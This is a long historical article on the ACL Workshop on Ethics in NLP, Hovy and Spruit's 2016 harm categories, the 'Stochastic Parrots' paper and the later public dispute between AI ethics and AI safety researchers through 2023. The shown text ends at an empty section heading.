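# The Workshop on Ethics in NLP and the later divide between AI ethics and AI safety

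## The workshop, its founding paper and its agenda, 2016 to 2018

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems which analyse or produce human language, such as translation programs, speech recognizers and chatbots. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, held its first Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing (EthNLP) in Valencia on 4 April 2017. A second followed in New Orleans in June 2018. Two of the Valencia organizers, Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Margaret Mitchell of Google, later co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), a critique of large language models, which are systems that learn to predict pieces of text from the text around them. That paper became a reference point in a public quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, so the workshop is an obvious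 place to look for the quarrel's origins.

The AI ethics community focuses on fairness, accountability and the harm that AI systems do, or could soon do, to identifiable people and groups. The AI safety community works on alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims that people intend for it), loss of control and catastrophic risk. Its gravest concern is existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In 2016 AI safety was still a small, largely theoretical field, though a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had made its concerns known well beyond specialists.

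### The paper behind the workshop

The workshop grew out of a short position paper, *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (Hovy and Spruit, 2016). Dirk Hovy was an NLP researcher in Copenhagen, and Shannon Spruit worked on the ethics of technology in Delft. They asked why NLP had discussed ethics so little when it dealt so closely with human behaviour. Their answer was that NLP had long relied on newswire and novels, whose authors were remote from the research, so the boards that review experiments on human subjects had no reason to examine it. Social media changed this because people who post online are alive and can be reached, and their wording reveals something about their age, gender and background.

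To show how little discussion of ethics there had been, Hovy and Spruit searched the ACL Anthology, the society's archive of papers, for "ethic*". They got three results: a panel discussion, a book review and one paper mostly about legal and quality questions in data sets. The search is a rough measure because, as Fort and Couillault pointed out in *Yes, We Care!*, many NLP articles raise ethical concerns without mentioning them in the title or keywords. One example is the 2011 article "Amazon Mechanical Turk: Gold mine or coal mine?", about crowdworkers, which Hovy and Spruit cite in a footnote.

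The founding paper argued that NLP researchers had stayed quiet while others led a public debate that was mostly about "exaggerated dangers". It cited a Business Insider story in which Bill Gates shared Elon Musk's fear of AI wiping out humanity, a New Yorker article called "The Doomsday Invention", and an NBC News item on controlling dangerous AI before it controls us. It called for practitioners to "take back the initiative".

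This was partly an early round of the later quarrel, but Hovy and Spruit's target was press coverage, and they complained just as much about people who dismiss AI altogether. They also cited the Future of Life Institute's research priorities, by Stuart Russell and colleagues, as a step towards handling privacy, policy and security. They did not argue that attention to existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms, which later became known as the distraction argument. Instead, they explained the fear psychologically. People judge a danger as more important when they can easily call it to mind, and Hovy and Spruit thought the "frantic public discussion" of AI was to some extent a case of this. They did not examine whether the fear might also be correct.

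Most of the paper is a vocabulary of harms, which they took from the ethics of technology.

*Exclusion* starts in the data, because every collection of text over-represents some group. A model built as if all language resembled its training sample will do worse on everyone else. Hovy and Spruit's example is language technology that works better for white men from California than for women or for citizens of Latino or Arab descent. They cited studies in which standard tools scored lower on the language of young people and ethnic minorities. Simply using less text from the over-represented group can partly remedy the problem.

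*Overgeneralization* comes from the model. A program that guesses personal traits will sometimes be wrong. A wrong guess about age can be merely funny, as when someone gets an email congratulating them on retirement on their 30th birthday, but the same technique can also be used to predict sexual orientation or religion. Hovy and Spruit proposed asking, "would a false answer be worse than no answer?" If so, the designer can have the system abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold. Acting on false guesses also risks *bias confirmation*, in which the output seems to confirm what people already believed about a group.

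*Exposure* concerns what researchers choose to study. Overexposure occurs when they keep reporting that one group's language is hard to process, which may lead readers to think of the group itself as difficult or abnormal. Underexposure is the neglect of most of the world's languages. In a sample of Twitter data from 2013, 11 of the 31 most frequent languages had no treebank, the grammatically annotated text used to train parsers. Existing English tools make English easier to study, and that research produces more English tools.

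Finally, *dual use* means that one technique can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Statistical analysis of writing style can identify the author of a historical text, but it can also unmask a political dissident. Methods that detect fake reviews can also generate them. Hovy and Spruit thought individual researchers could do little about dual use and called on the research community to act together.

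All of these harms affect people living now and come from systems that work roughly as their makers intended or fail in ordinary ways. The scheme does not cover systems that escape their makers' control. Dual use comes closest to the concerns of AI safety, because there is no upper limit to the scale of misuse, but the examples given are censorship and fake reviews.

### Valencia, 2017

Hovy and Spruit organized the workshop with Mitchell, Bender, Michael Strube of the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies (HITS) and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research. Bloomberg, Google and HITS sponsored it. The proceedings, ACL's *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (2017), contain 13 papers, presented as four talks, eight posters and a demonstration. The invited speakers were Graeme Hirst, an NLP professor from Toronto; Quirine Eijkman, who studied security governance and human rights at Leiden;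 Jason Baldridge of the company People Pattern; and Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher from Bath whose interests included transparency and AI ethics.

The organizers grouped the talks into a session on gender and another on "Data and Design", each with a discussant from outside the authors' field, and ended the day with a panel. The posters covered topics including automated scoring, clinical text and health research on social media. None of the 13 titles concerns superintelligence or loss of control. In HITS's *The Dark Side of Natural Language Processing* (2017), a statement from the day of the workshop, Strube asked for the standards of medical research and warned colleagues to consider how others might misuse their work.

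Two of the posters show what the agenda meant in practice. Tatman (2017), in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, used popular "accent challenge" videos, in which people say where they are from and read out a list of words. Tatman chose 80 speakers, eight men and eight women from each of California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland, then checked the captions by hand and calculated the word error rate, roughly the share of words that the software gets wrong. The statistical model accounted for differences between individual speakers and for the year of upload, because the software improved over time.

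Captions were less accurate for women than for men (t(78) = -3.5, p < 0.01), with the widest gaps in New Zealand and New England. They were also reliably worse for Scots than for speakers from the United States or New Zealand. Scotland's small population cannot explain this, since New Zealand has fewer people and its speakers got more accurate captions. Tatman then tested whether women's higher pitch caused the gender gap by shifting one woman's recording up and down in steps of 20 Hz. Across seven versions the software made nine errors in 434 words, about 2 percent, and pitch had no significant effect. The question remains open because the test used only one careful speaker in a quiet room. The cause of the main result is also uncertain, since Tatman suspected unbalanced training data but could not inspect Google's system. The word list was unusually hard, with isolated words that had several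 possible pronunciations, so the study is better evidence of differences between groups than of error rates in ordinary speech.

Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, examined the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, a training dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs from which models learn whether one sentence follows from another. Crowdworkers created the pairs by reading the caption of a photograph they could not see and writing a new sentence that was definitely true of the photo, might be true, or was definitely false. Rudinger and colleagues suspected that people with so little information would rely on stereotypes.

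They measured this with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(w1, w2) = log( P(w1, w2) / (P(w1) × P(w2)) )

Here w1 is a word in the caption and w2 a word in the worker's sentence. The value is zero if the two words are independent and rises as they occur together more often than chance would predict. Among the sentences that "might be true", the words most strongly tied to "women" included "gossip" and "husbands", and those tied to "men" included "supervisors" and "engineers". Some individual sentences were worse. Given a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, one worker wrote that the Muslims were terrorists.

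The associations with race and nationality were weaker than those with gender, in part because workers who needed a false sentence often swapped one nationality for another. Rudinger and colleagues trained no model on the data, so they showed that it contained stereotypes a system could learn, but not that any system had learned them. They called the expected result overgeneralization, a term from Hovy and Spruit. Tatman, then a student at Bender's university, also cited Hovy and Spruit to support the point that unequal accuracy is an ethical matter, and thanked Bender for comments.

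The programme committee, which reviewed the submissions, included Miles Brundage, who later became known for AI policy work at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. The committee had more than 150 members, so his membership is slim evidence of any exchange between the communities. It does suggest that interests in AI policy and NLP ethics had not yet become rival affiliations.

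### New Orleans, 2018

Mitchell, Hovy and Strube organized the second workshop with the philosopher Mark Alfano. Bender was not among the organizers. The call for papers, ACL's *Second Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing*, listed exclusion, overgeneralization, exposure and dual use alongside bias and privacy, so the 2016 scheme was now part of the official agenda. ACL's *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (2018) records fewer submissions than for the first workshop, five invited speakers and three contributed talks. Only two of those talks have a paper in the volume, because authors could choose not to publish there.

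Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser studied how chatbots respond to sexual harassment in a paper for the *Proceedings of the Second ACL Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing*, edited by Alfano, Hovy and colleagues (2018). Commercial assistants mostly avoided answering. Systems that had learned from data sometimes replied in ways a user could take for flirtation, and so did Cercas Curry and Rieser's own system, although they had trained it on "clean" data. They took this as a sign that biased data was not the cause of such replies. Tatman, by contrast, had suspected that unbalanced training data caused the errors in YouTube's captions.

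The other, *On the Utility of Lay Summaries and AI Safety Disclosures* (Schmaltz, 2018), proposed that papers on systems for human users include a short summary for the general public and a short "AI Safety Disclosure" describing how the system might fail. In a sample disclosure for a grammar corrector, Schmaltz warns that some users would probably be children, that the program might flip gendered pronouns or produce phrases offensive to at-risk groups, and that learners might copy its mistakes or come to depend on it. The additions would be voluntary, and reviewers would not see them.

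Safety here meant reliability and the protection of vulnerable users, which is close to what AI ethics meant by harm. Schmaltz also mentioned "long-term risks" of an unknown kind and referred approvingly to the Future of Life Institute's public outreach. The survey of related work opens by treating "AI safety and research ethics" as a single literature, with Hovy and Spruit as the first example, a grouping that an author at an ethics workshop in 2018 could still use without explanation.

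### Earlier meetings

The Valencia workshop was the first under ACL's name, but the field had already held meetings on ethics. Fort, Adda and Cohen (2016), in *Éthique et traitement automatique des langues et de la parole*, trace a series that began in November 2014, when about 60 people attended a study day held by the French NLP association ATALA. The ETeRNAL workshop followed in Caen on 22 June 2015. Its call for papers, *Workshop on NLP and Ethics* (Fort, 2015), covered sensitive data, crowdsourcing, bias in evaluation and whether researchers should be whistle-blowers. In one of the resulting papers, *Ethique conséquentialiste et traitement automatique des langues*, Lefeuvre, Antoine and Allegre (2015) present a typology of the risks of language technology.

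Unlike ETeRNAL, which was mainly French, ETHI-CA² had organizers from France, Britain, Germany and the United States. It met in Slovenia on 24 May 2016 at LREC, the international conference on language resources. The organizers' announcement, AUDITORY list's *ETHI-CA² 2016*, called the lack of workshops on ethics a "surprising if not shocking white spot", although ETeRNAL had met in Caen less than a year earlier. Researchers in the field did not all read one another's work, so it was easy to claim to be first.

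Some NLP researchers were also already interested in ethics when Hovy and Spruit wrote their paper. When Fort and Couillault surveyed NLP researchers in 2015, 200 people completed the international version. Of these, 77 percent wanted ethics among the topics in conference calls for papers, and 52.5 percent considered themselves responsible for the uses of what they made. People who care about ethics are more likely to complete a survey about it, and the designers admitted that their questions were biased in the same direction. Karën Fort and Gilles Adda, who had organized ETeRNAL, sat on the Valencia programme committee.

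The French organizers also viewed the fear of AI differently from Hovy and Spruit, who thought practitioners had to regain control of the debate. Fort and colleagues thought the fear helped their cause. They credited the new interest in ethics partly to European funding rules and partly to the alarm about AI progress voiced in the Future of Life Institute's letter. They also seriously considered the "singularity", the point at which AI could act on its own and people could no longer switch it off. They reasoned that if it were possible, the risk would be infinite and precaution would require curbing such research at once, but they noted reasons to doubt that it was possible.

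### From workshop to rules

By July 2018, the specialist workshops were receiving fewer submissions and the main conferences were including ethics in their own calls for papers, according to *Éthique et traitement automatique des langues* (Fort and Amblard, 2018). ACL then adopted the June 2018 version of the Association for Computing Machinery's ethics code. According to a short chronology in *Modeling the Sacred* (2024), EMNLP, one of the field's large conferences, reserved the right in 2020 to reject papers on ethical grounds, and ACL's main conference did the same in 2021.

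Most of the people who ran the new reviews had also run the workshops. According to ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, the committee Fort and Hovy chaired at EMNLP 2020 examined 15 papers and rejected six, while Fort and Bender's committee at the 2021 conference of ACL's North American chapter (NAACL) examined 113 and rejected four. Bender (2024) described examining more papers as an "educational strategy". *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020) questioned whether ACL had the resources or the standing to act as ethical gatekeeper.

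In 2022 NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* made a form on ethics and reproducibility compulsory for publication at that conference. Four years earlier, Schmaltz had anticipated that, with such tools, authors might repeat the same few points from paper to paper and readers might ignore them. The same concern appears in the title of a 2026 paper, *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*

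## The 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" and its debt to the workshop

In 2021, when Bender co-chaired NAACL's ethics committee, she and Mitchell published the paper that made them known outside NLP. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked what could go wrong as language models grew and whether the field needed larger ones. They reviewed existing research, with 158 references, rather than running experiments, and presented the paper in March at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

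### The authors and Google

Timnit Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team together. The paper's first page lists four authors, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell. According to the acknowledgements, seven people wrote the paper, but some had to remove their names because their employer required it. The slides for Bender's 2021 talk *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* list the other three as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

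In late 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. Gebru set conditions for agreeing and said she would otherwise work out a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant work, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules by moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her correspondence for evidence of how Google treated Gebru. UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021) called the reasons for their departure "unsettled" and reported that both women stood by the paper's scholarship.

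### Energy, data and documentation

The paper's first topic is energy. Emma Strubell and colleagues had estimated in 2019 that one training procedure for a Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The procedure included neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many network designs, so the figure does not describe an ordinary training run. The estimate for training BERT, a widely used Google model, was roughly the energy of one flight across the United States. Google researchers led by David Patterson later argued that the 284-tonne figure was about 88 times too high for the search Google had actually run.

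The argument about fairness does not depend on the exact number. Bender and colleagues asked why people in the Maldives, or the 800,000 Sudanese affected by floods in 2020, should suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Cost also limits who can do the research. Strubell estimated that gaining 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, took about $150,000 of computing.

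The second topic is the data, which doesn't represent everyone equally even when it is collected from the whole web. At every stage, some people are more likely to be included than others. OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 percent of Reddit's US users were men, and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8 to 15 percent were women or girls. Harassment drives some people off the large platforms to smaller sites, which crawlers are less likely to find because fewer pages link to them.

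Filtering then removes more text. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, the training text for its Switch-C model, leaves out every web page that contains any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words concern sex, and a handful are racial slurs or white supremacist terms. The list includes "twink", slang for a slim, young-looking gay man, so if someone on a gay forum uses it about himself, the whole page is removed. Bender and colleagues accepted that the list might catch pornography and some hate speech, but argued that it also suppresses text in which LGBTQ people describe themselves favourably or reclaim slurs. They had not measured how much was lost, but Jesse Dodge and colleagues, whose work Bender cited in her slides that September, examined the corpus and found that the list disproportionately removed text from and about minorities.

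A developer who downloads the corpus cannot see what is missing. Bender and colleagues called this "documentation debt", which arises when a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Correcting the word list would not correct a model already trained on the filtered pages. Developers would have to retrain it, and Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to do that often. The same expense causes what they called "value-lock", where a model preserves the language of an earlier moment while social movements such as Black Lives Matter change how people write. They recommended budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as the budget covers.

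All these figures date from 2021 or earlier. The largest model the paper listed, Switch-C, had about 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and was trained on 745 gigabytes of text. By 2024 Bender was describing collections of trillions of words, most of them undocumented. VentureBeat's *With GPT-4, dangers of 'Stochastic Parrots' remain, say researchers* noted in 2023 that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the make-up of its training data.

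### Form without meaning

The paper's most famous claim came from an earlier one, "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), by Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. NLU stands for natural language understanding. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers can use them to convey. To understand an expression, in their account, is to work out what the speaker is using it to convey. A language model's training data contains only the expressions, so they concluded that a system trained on form alone cannot learn the relation, however much text it processes.

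They illustrated this with an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how building it went. The octopus has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut, so it can't give a useful answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea back to John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning, and to Stevan Harnad's comparison with learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

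The 2021 paper described a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences by probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Stochastic means involving chance. Bender and colleagues argued that the output seems to make sense because readers automatically imagine a speaker with beliefs and intentions, even when there is none. To explain high scores on tests of understanding, they cited studies in which models had relied on accidental cues in the questions.

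### The harms and the remedies

"Stochastic Parrots" lists several harms that do not depend on its claim about meaning. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had extracted personal information from a language model's training data, and larger models leaked more easily. This is a problem whether or not the model understands the names and addresses it prints. Biased classifiers can also cause harm. If a company built a moderation tool on a model trained with the 400-word filter, the training data would contain very few friendly uses of "twink", so the tool might flag a gay user's post as abuse. The user may never learn why the post was removed, and this can happen without anyone mistaking the machine for a person.

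Text only needs to be fluent to work as propaganda. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse had prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 to write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. Extremists could fill a message board with such text to make a recruit feel surrounded by people who agree.

The claim matters more for the charge that NLP was wasting its effort. If models only "cheat" their way through tests of understanding, then years of work on beating those tests have taught researchers little about understanding. The charge is much weaker if the models do understand something. The concern about misplaced trust also depends on the claim, but to a lesser extent. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. A system with a better grasp of the situation might have avoided the error. But Bender and colleagues also stressed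 that nobody is accountable for the truth of synthetic text, and that would remain a problem even if the system understood the text.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" mostly recommends steps for researchers to take before they build anything. It recommends reporting energy use and holding a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. It also recommends value sensitive design, a method for identifying the people a system will affect, including those who never use it, and designing around their values. For the word filter, this would mean asking LGBTQ people which sites and words matter to them, choosing texts to include rather than only words to exclude, and recording what the filter removed.

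Bender and colleagues thought large models might still be worth using in some cases. Better language models had improved speech recognition, which can provide captions for deaf people. If speech recognition proved to need large models, Bender and colleagues suggested treating the matter as a dual-use problem and looking for ways to limit the harm, such as watermarks that make synthetic text detectable.

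### The dispute over understanding

The simplest objection is that language models have since done what the theory ruled out. The blogger segyges points out in *polly wants a better argument* that some models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult. A commenter on the essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls that Bender and Koller also thought no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals".

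Bender's main reply is about the training data. In March 2025 she debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had led a well-known paper on "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she said that the claim that a system understands is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that nobody can assess the claim while the data stays hidden. A good answer may show only how closely the system models its training text. This is a fair reply to the catapult example, since people have written plenty about catapults online. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks do not show understanding, but thought people could judge it by probing a system in conversation.

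Success with invented rules is harder to explain this way. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports initial results from tasks modelled on constructed languages, in which the meaning of an instruction conflicts with familiar word patterns. Across three families of rules, the models' answers shifted in the direction predicted by the meaning. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and most models followed most of them. The effect appeared even in base models, which are trained only to predict text. Familiar patterns still strongly influenced the answers, and the preprint does not claim that the models have human-like understanding.

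More evidence comes from interpretability research, which examines the mechanisms inside a network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reviewed this work in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* and concluded that the view of models as mere imitators is "increasingly untenable", but only when the findings are combined with a theory of what understanding is. They also found that models differ from people in running many dissimilar mechanisms side by side. Their conclusion bears on the 2021 paper's claim that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", because researchers can look for such a model inside the network. It has less bearing on communicative intent, because someone who defines meaning by what a speaker is trying to convey can accept these findings and still say that there is no speaker.

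Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, offers an alternative explanation of apparent reasoning, in which the system models the distribution of word forms and the people testing it interpret the output as reasoning. She considers claims of capability unsupported unless someone has a theory of how the system, as built, produces the right answers. This standard is demanding, but interpretability researchers are trying to supply such a theory, so their results could in principle count against her view.

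A mathematical proof from 2026 is a more serious difficulty. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released it on 20 November. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

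Bender had told an audience in 2024 that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*. She had also told TIME that expecting a system to learn what is not in its training data is "expecting magic". No model's training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and chance does not produce 17 million valid lines. A defender of the parrot view could answer that a formal proof is the purest case of manipulating form, that a person steered the work, and that a checker can throw out bad attempts. This answer may save the definition of meaning, but the defender must then concede that a system can do extraordinary things without meaning in that sense, which makes the definition little help in predicting what the next model will do.

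The proof also contradicted Bubeck's prediction, made in the 2025 debate, that people would not accept a mathematical breakthrough from a language model until they could fully grasp it. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

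*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the field as still "deeply divided" on whether models understand. Some of that disagreement is about what words mean. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* says the critique is refuted on some readings and valid on others, and attributes the confusion to a phrase that nobody had defined clearly.

### Why the claim bears on existential risk

Arguments for existential risk from AI usually begin with the prospect of systems that plan and act better than people. Someone who thinks a language model only recombines text has less reason to expect such systems and more reason to suspect that talk of superintelligence is advertising. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, presents Gebru's explanation of what language models "actually are" alongside the suggestion that apocalyptic stories about AI are a marketing scheme.

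However, a system's lack of understanding is a weak reason to think it is not dangerous, because the danger depends on what the system can do. In the 2021 paper's own example of extremist recruitment, a machine does damage without understanding anything. When Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", the answer does not depend on whether Claude grasped what a prime number is. Someone could also think that models understand a good deal and that the risk of extinction is small.

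Bender and colleagues did not discuss existential risk in their 2021 paper. They thanked several people for comments and discussion, including Miles Brundage, who had been on the Valencia programme committee, Jack Clark, who had worked with Brundage on policy at OpenAI, and Iason Gabriel, a DeepMind philosopher who had written about alignment. They cited a report on releasing language models that Clark and Brundage had helped to write, and took a figure on the growth of computing from Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive. Commenting on a draft does not mean agreeing with it, but people on both sides of the later quarrel were evidently still reading each other's work.

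### What the paper owes to the workshop

The clearest link between the Valencia workshop and the 2021 paper is the people involved. Bender and Mitchell helped organize the workshop and co-wrote the paper, which cites work by two of their fellow organizers, Wallach and Hovy. The paper also returns to earlier concerns, such as training data that over-represents some groups and research that neglects most of the world's languages.

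The documentation methods are a more specific link. When Bender and colleagues told researchers to document their data and models, they cited three schemes:

- *Data statements*, by Bender and Batya Friedman (2018), record why someone collected a set of texts, which variety of a language it contains, who produced and annotated it, and in what situation. A short version takes 60 to 100 words.
- *Datasheets for datasets*, by Gebru, Wallach and colleagues (2018), document the origin, contents and intended uses of datasets of any kind.
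- *Model cards*, by Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues (2019), describe what a trained model is for and how well it works under different conditions, including for different groups of people.

Each scheme had at least one Valencia organizer among its authors.

Bender was also teaching the workshop's ideas shortly before the paper appeared. In July 2020 she and Hovy taught bias, dual use and privacy in a tutorial, *Integrating Ethics in the NLP curriculum* (Bender, Hovy and Schofield, 2020). That October she gave a talk at the University of Maryland, *A Typology of Ethical Risks in Language Technology* (Bender, 2020). She went through Hovy and Spruit's 2016 categories, cited the Valencia proceedings and Tatman's study of captions, and recommended another of the workshop's papers, Brian Larson's on gender as a variable. She thought the categories useful but "not a typology", and classified risks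 by who is harmed instead. Towards the end she asked, "Too big to document = too big to deploy?" The talk also included GPT-3 writing as a conspiracy theorist, the arrest over a bad translation, the trade-off with speech recognition and the idea of watermarks, all of which are in the 2021 paper.

The reference list, though, contains neither Hovy and Spruit's 2016 paper nor any of the 13 papers from Valencia. The only work by Hovy on the list is about versions of BERT for particular languages. Bender and colleagues used the term "dual use" without citing him for it, though they cited papers from other specialist workshops, on gender bias and abusive language. The workshop could still have influenced the paper, since by 2021 there were newer and more detailed studies of bias to cite, and people often leave out the source of ideas they have been teaching for years. But the missing citations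 make it difficult to treat the paper as a continuation of the workshop's research.

In the tutorial, Bender dated the start of her work on ethics in NLP to late 2016, when she began putting together a class. That was after Hovy and Spruit's paper but some months before the Valencia workshop, so the workshop was one of her early projects in the area, not what brought her to it.

Much of the 2021 paper's argument also came from outside the workshop. The case about energy relies on Strubell's work, and the attention to people who never use a system comes from value sensitive design, which Friedman helped to develop. The claim about meaning comes from linguistics and philosophy, through Bender's paper with Koller. That claim matches none of the workshop's categories of harm, but it is the part of the paper that gives readers reason to doubt existential risk.

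## The public dispute in the words of its participants, 2022 to 2026

The 2021 paper did not discuss existential risk. Gebru took up the subject in a Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), published on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The essay was about effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of them had concluded that the world's most pressing problem was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, because they feared it might wipe out humanity.

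Gebru argued that their money was speeding up the thing they feared. Rich backers who wanted "beneficial" AGI had committed $1 billion to OpenAI. OpenAI then released GPT-3 and set off a race to build larger models, which spread hateful text and disinformation. Anthropic, which describes itself as a safety company, had raised $704 million in 2021, mostly from billionaires linked to the movement. Gebru's evidence on Anthropic's funding is fairly direct. The link to OpenAI's founders is thinner, since it consists largely of conference appearances by Elon Musk and Peter Thiel and a remark by Musk that longtermism was close to his own philosophy. (Longtermism is the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously.)

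Effective altruists who discussed the essay on their forum disagreed about how to respond. One called such articles "bad-faith hit-pieces". Another thought that Gebru was wrong about the movement but that the best rebuttal would be to work on the harms she had listed.

### The pause letter

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By early May, 27,565 people had signed it. The letter opens with the claim that "extensive research" has shown profound risks from "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", and a footnote lists twelve works in support. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" comes first because the list is alphabetical.

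The cited researchers objected. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the citation claimed their support only for that sentence, not for the whole letter. This does little to meet their objection, because the 2021 paper doesn't support the sentence. It is about the risks of language models as they stood in 2020 and doesn't discuss machines that rival human intelligence.

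The four listed authors replied on 31 March. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", a phrase central to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wrote that the hypothetical risks were the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", as Coldewey (2023) reported in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter they say ‘ignores the actual harms’*. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatized by filtering the output of these systems.

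Gebru and colleagues also complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, which was an overstatement. The institute had asked in it whether machines should fill the information channels with propaganda, and had called for developers to be liable for harm. But the letter left out the exploitation of workers and the taking of data, and a pause on systems beyond GPT-4 would have left GPT-4 itself in use.

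Mitchell, by then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Tegmark answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

### The extinction statement and the word "schism"

The next public warning was a single sentence. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told O'Brien of the Associated Press that it was brief so that people who disagreed about the most likely dangers and the best remedies could all sign. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.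 The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said the world also had to deal with the damage AI was already doing.

The harms-focused side answered within weeks. Gebru signed a statement on AI harms, along with Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, and researchers from Google DeepMind. But Nelson cited a working group that wanted urgent attention for both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon", VentureBeat reported in *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

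In a July post, Bender told two journalists who had called the divide a schism that the word was ahistorical, because a schism requires "something that once was a whole and now is broken apart". The news site OODA Loop carried the opening of the post. The workshop's history mostly supports her. Hovy and Spruit were already complaining about exaggerated fears of AI in 2016, a year before the Valencia workshop, and the two research communities had never been one. Still, their members had cited one another, reviewed for the same workshop and commented on one another's drafts, and much of that contact was gone from the exchanges of 2023.

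### TESCREAL and *The AI Con*

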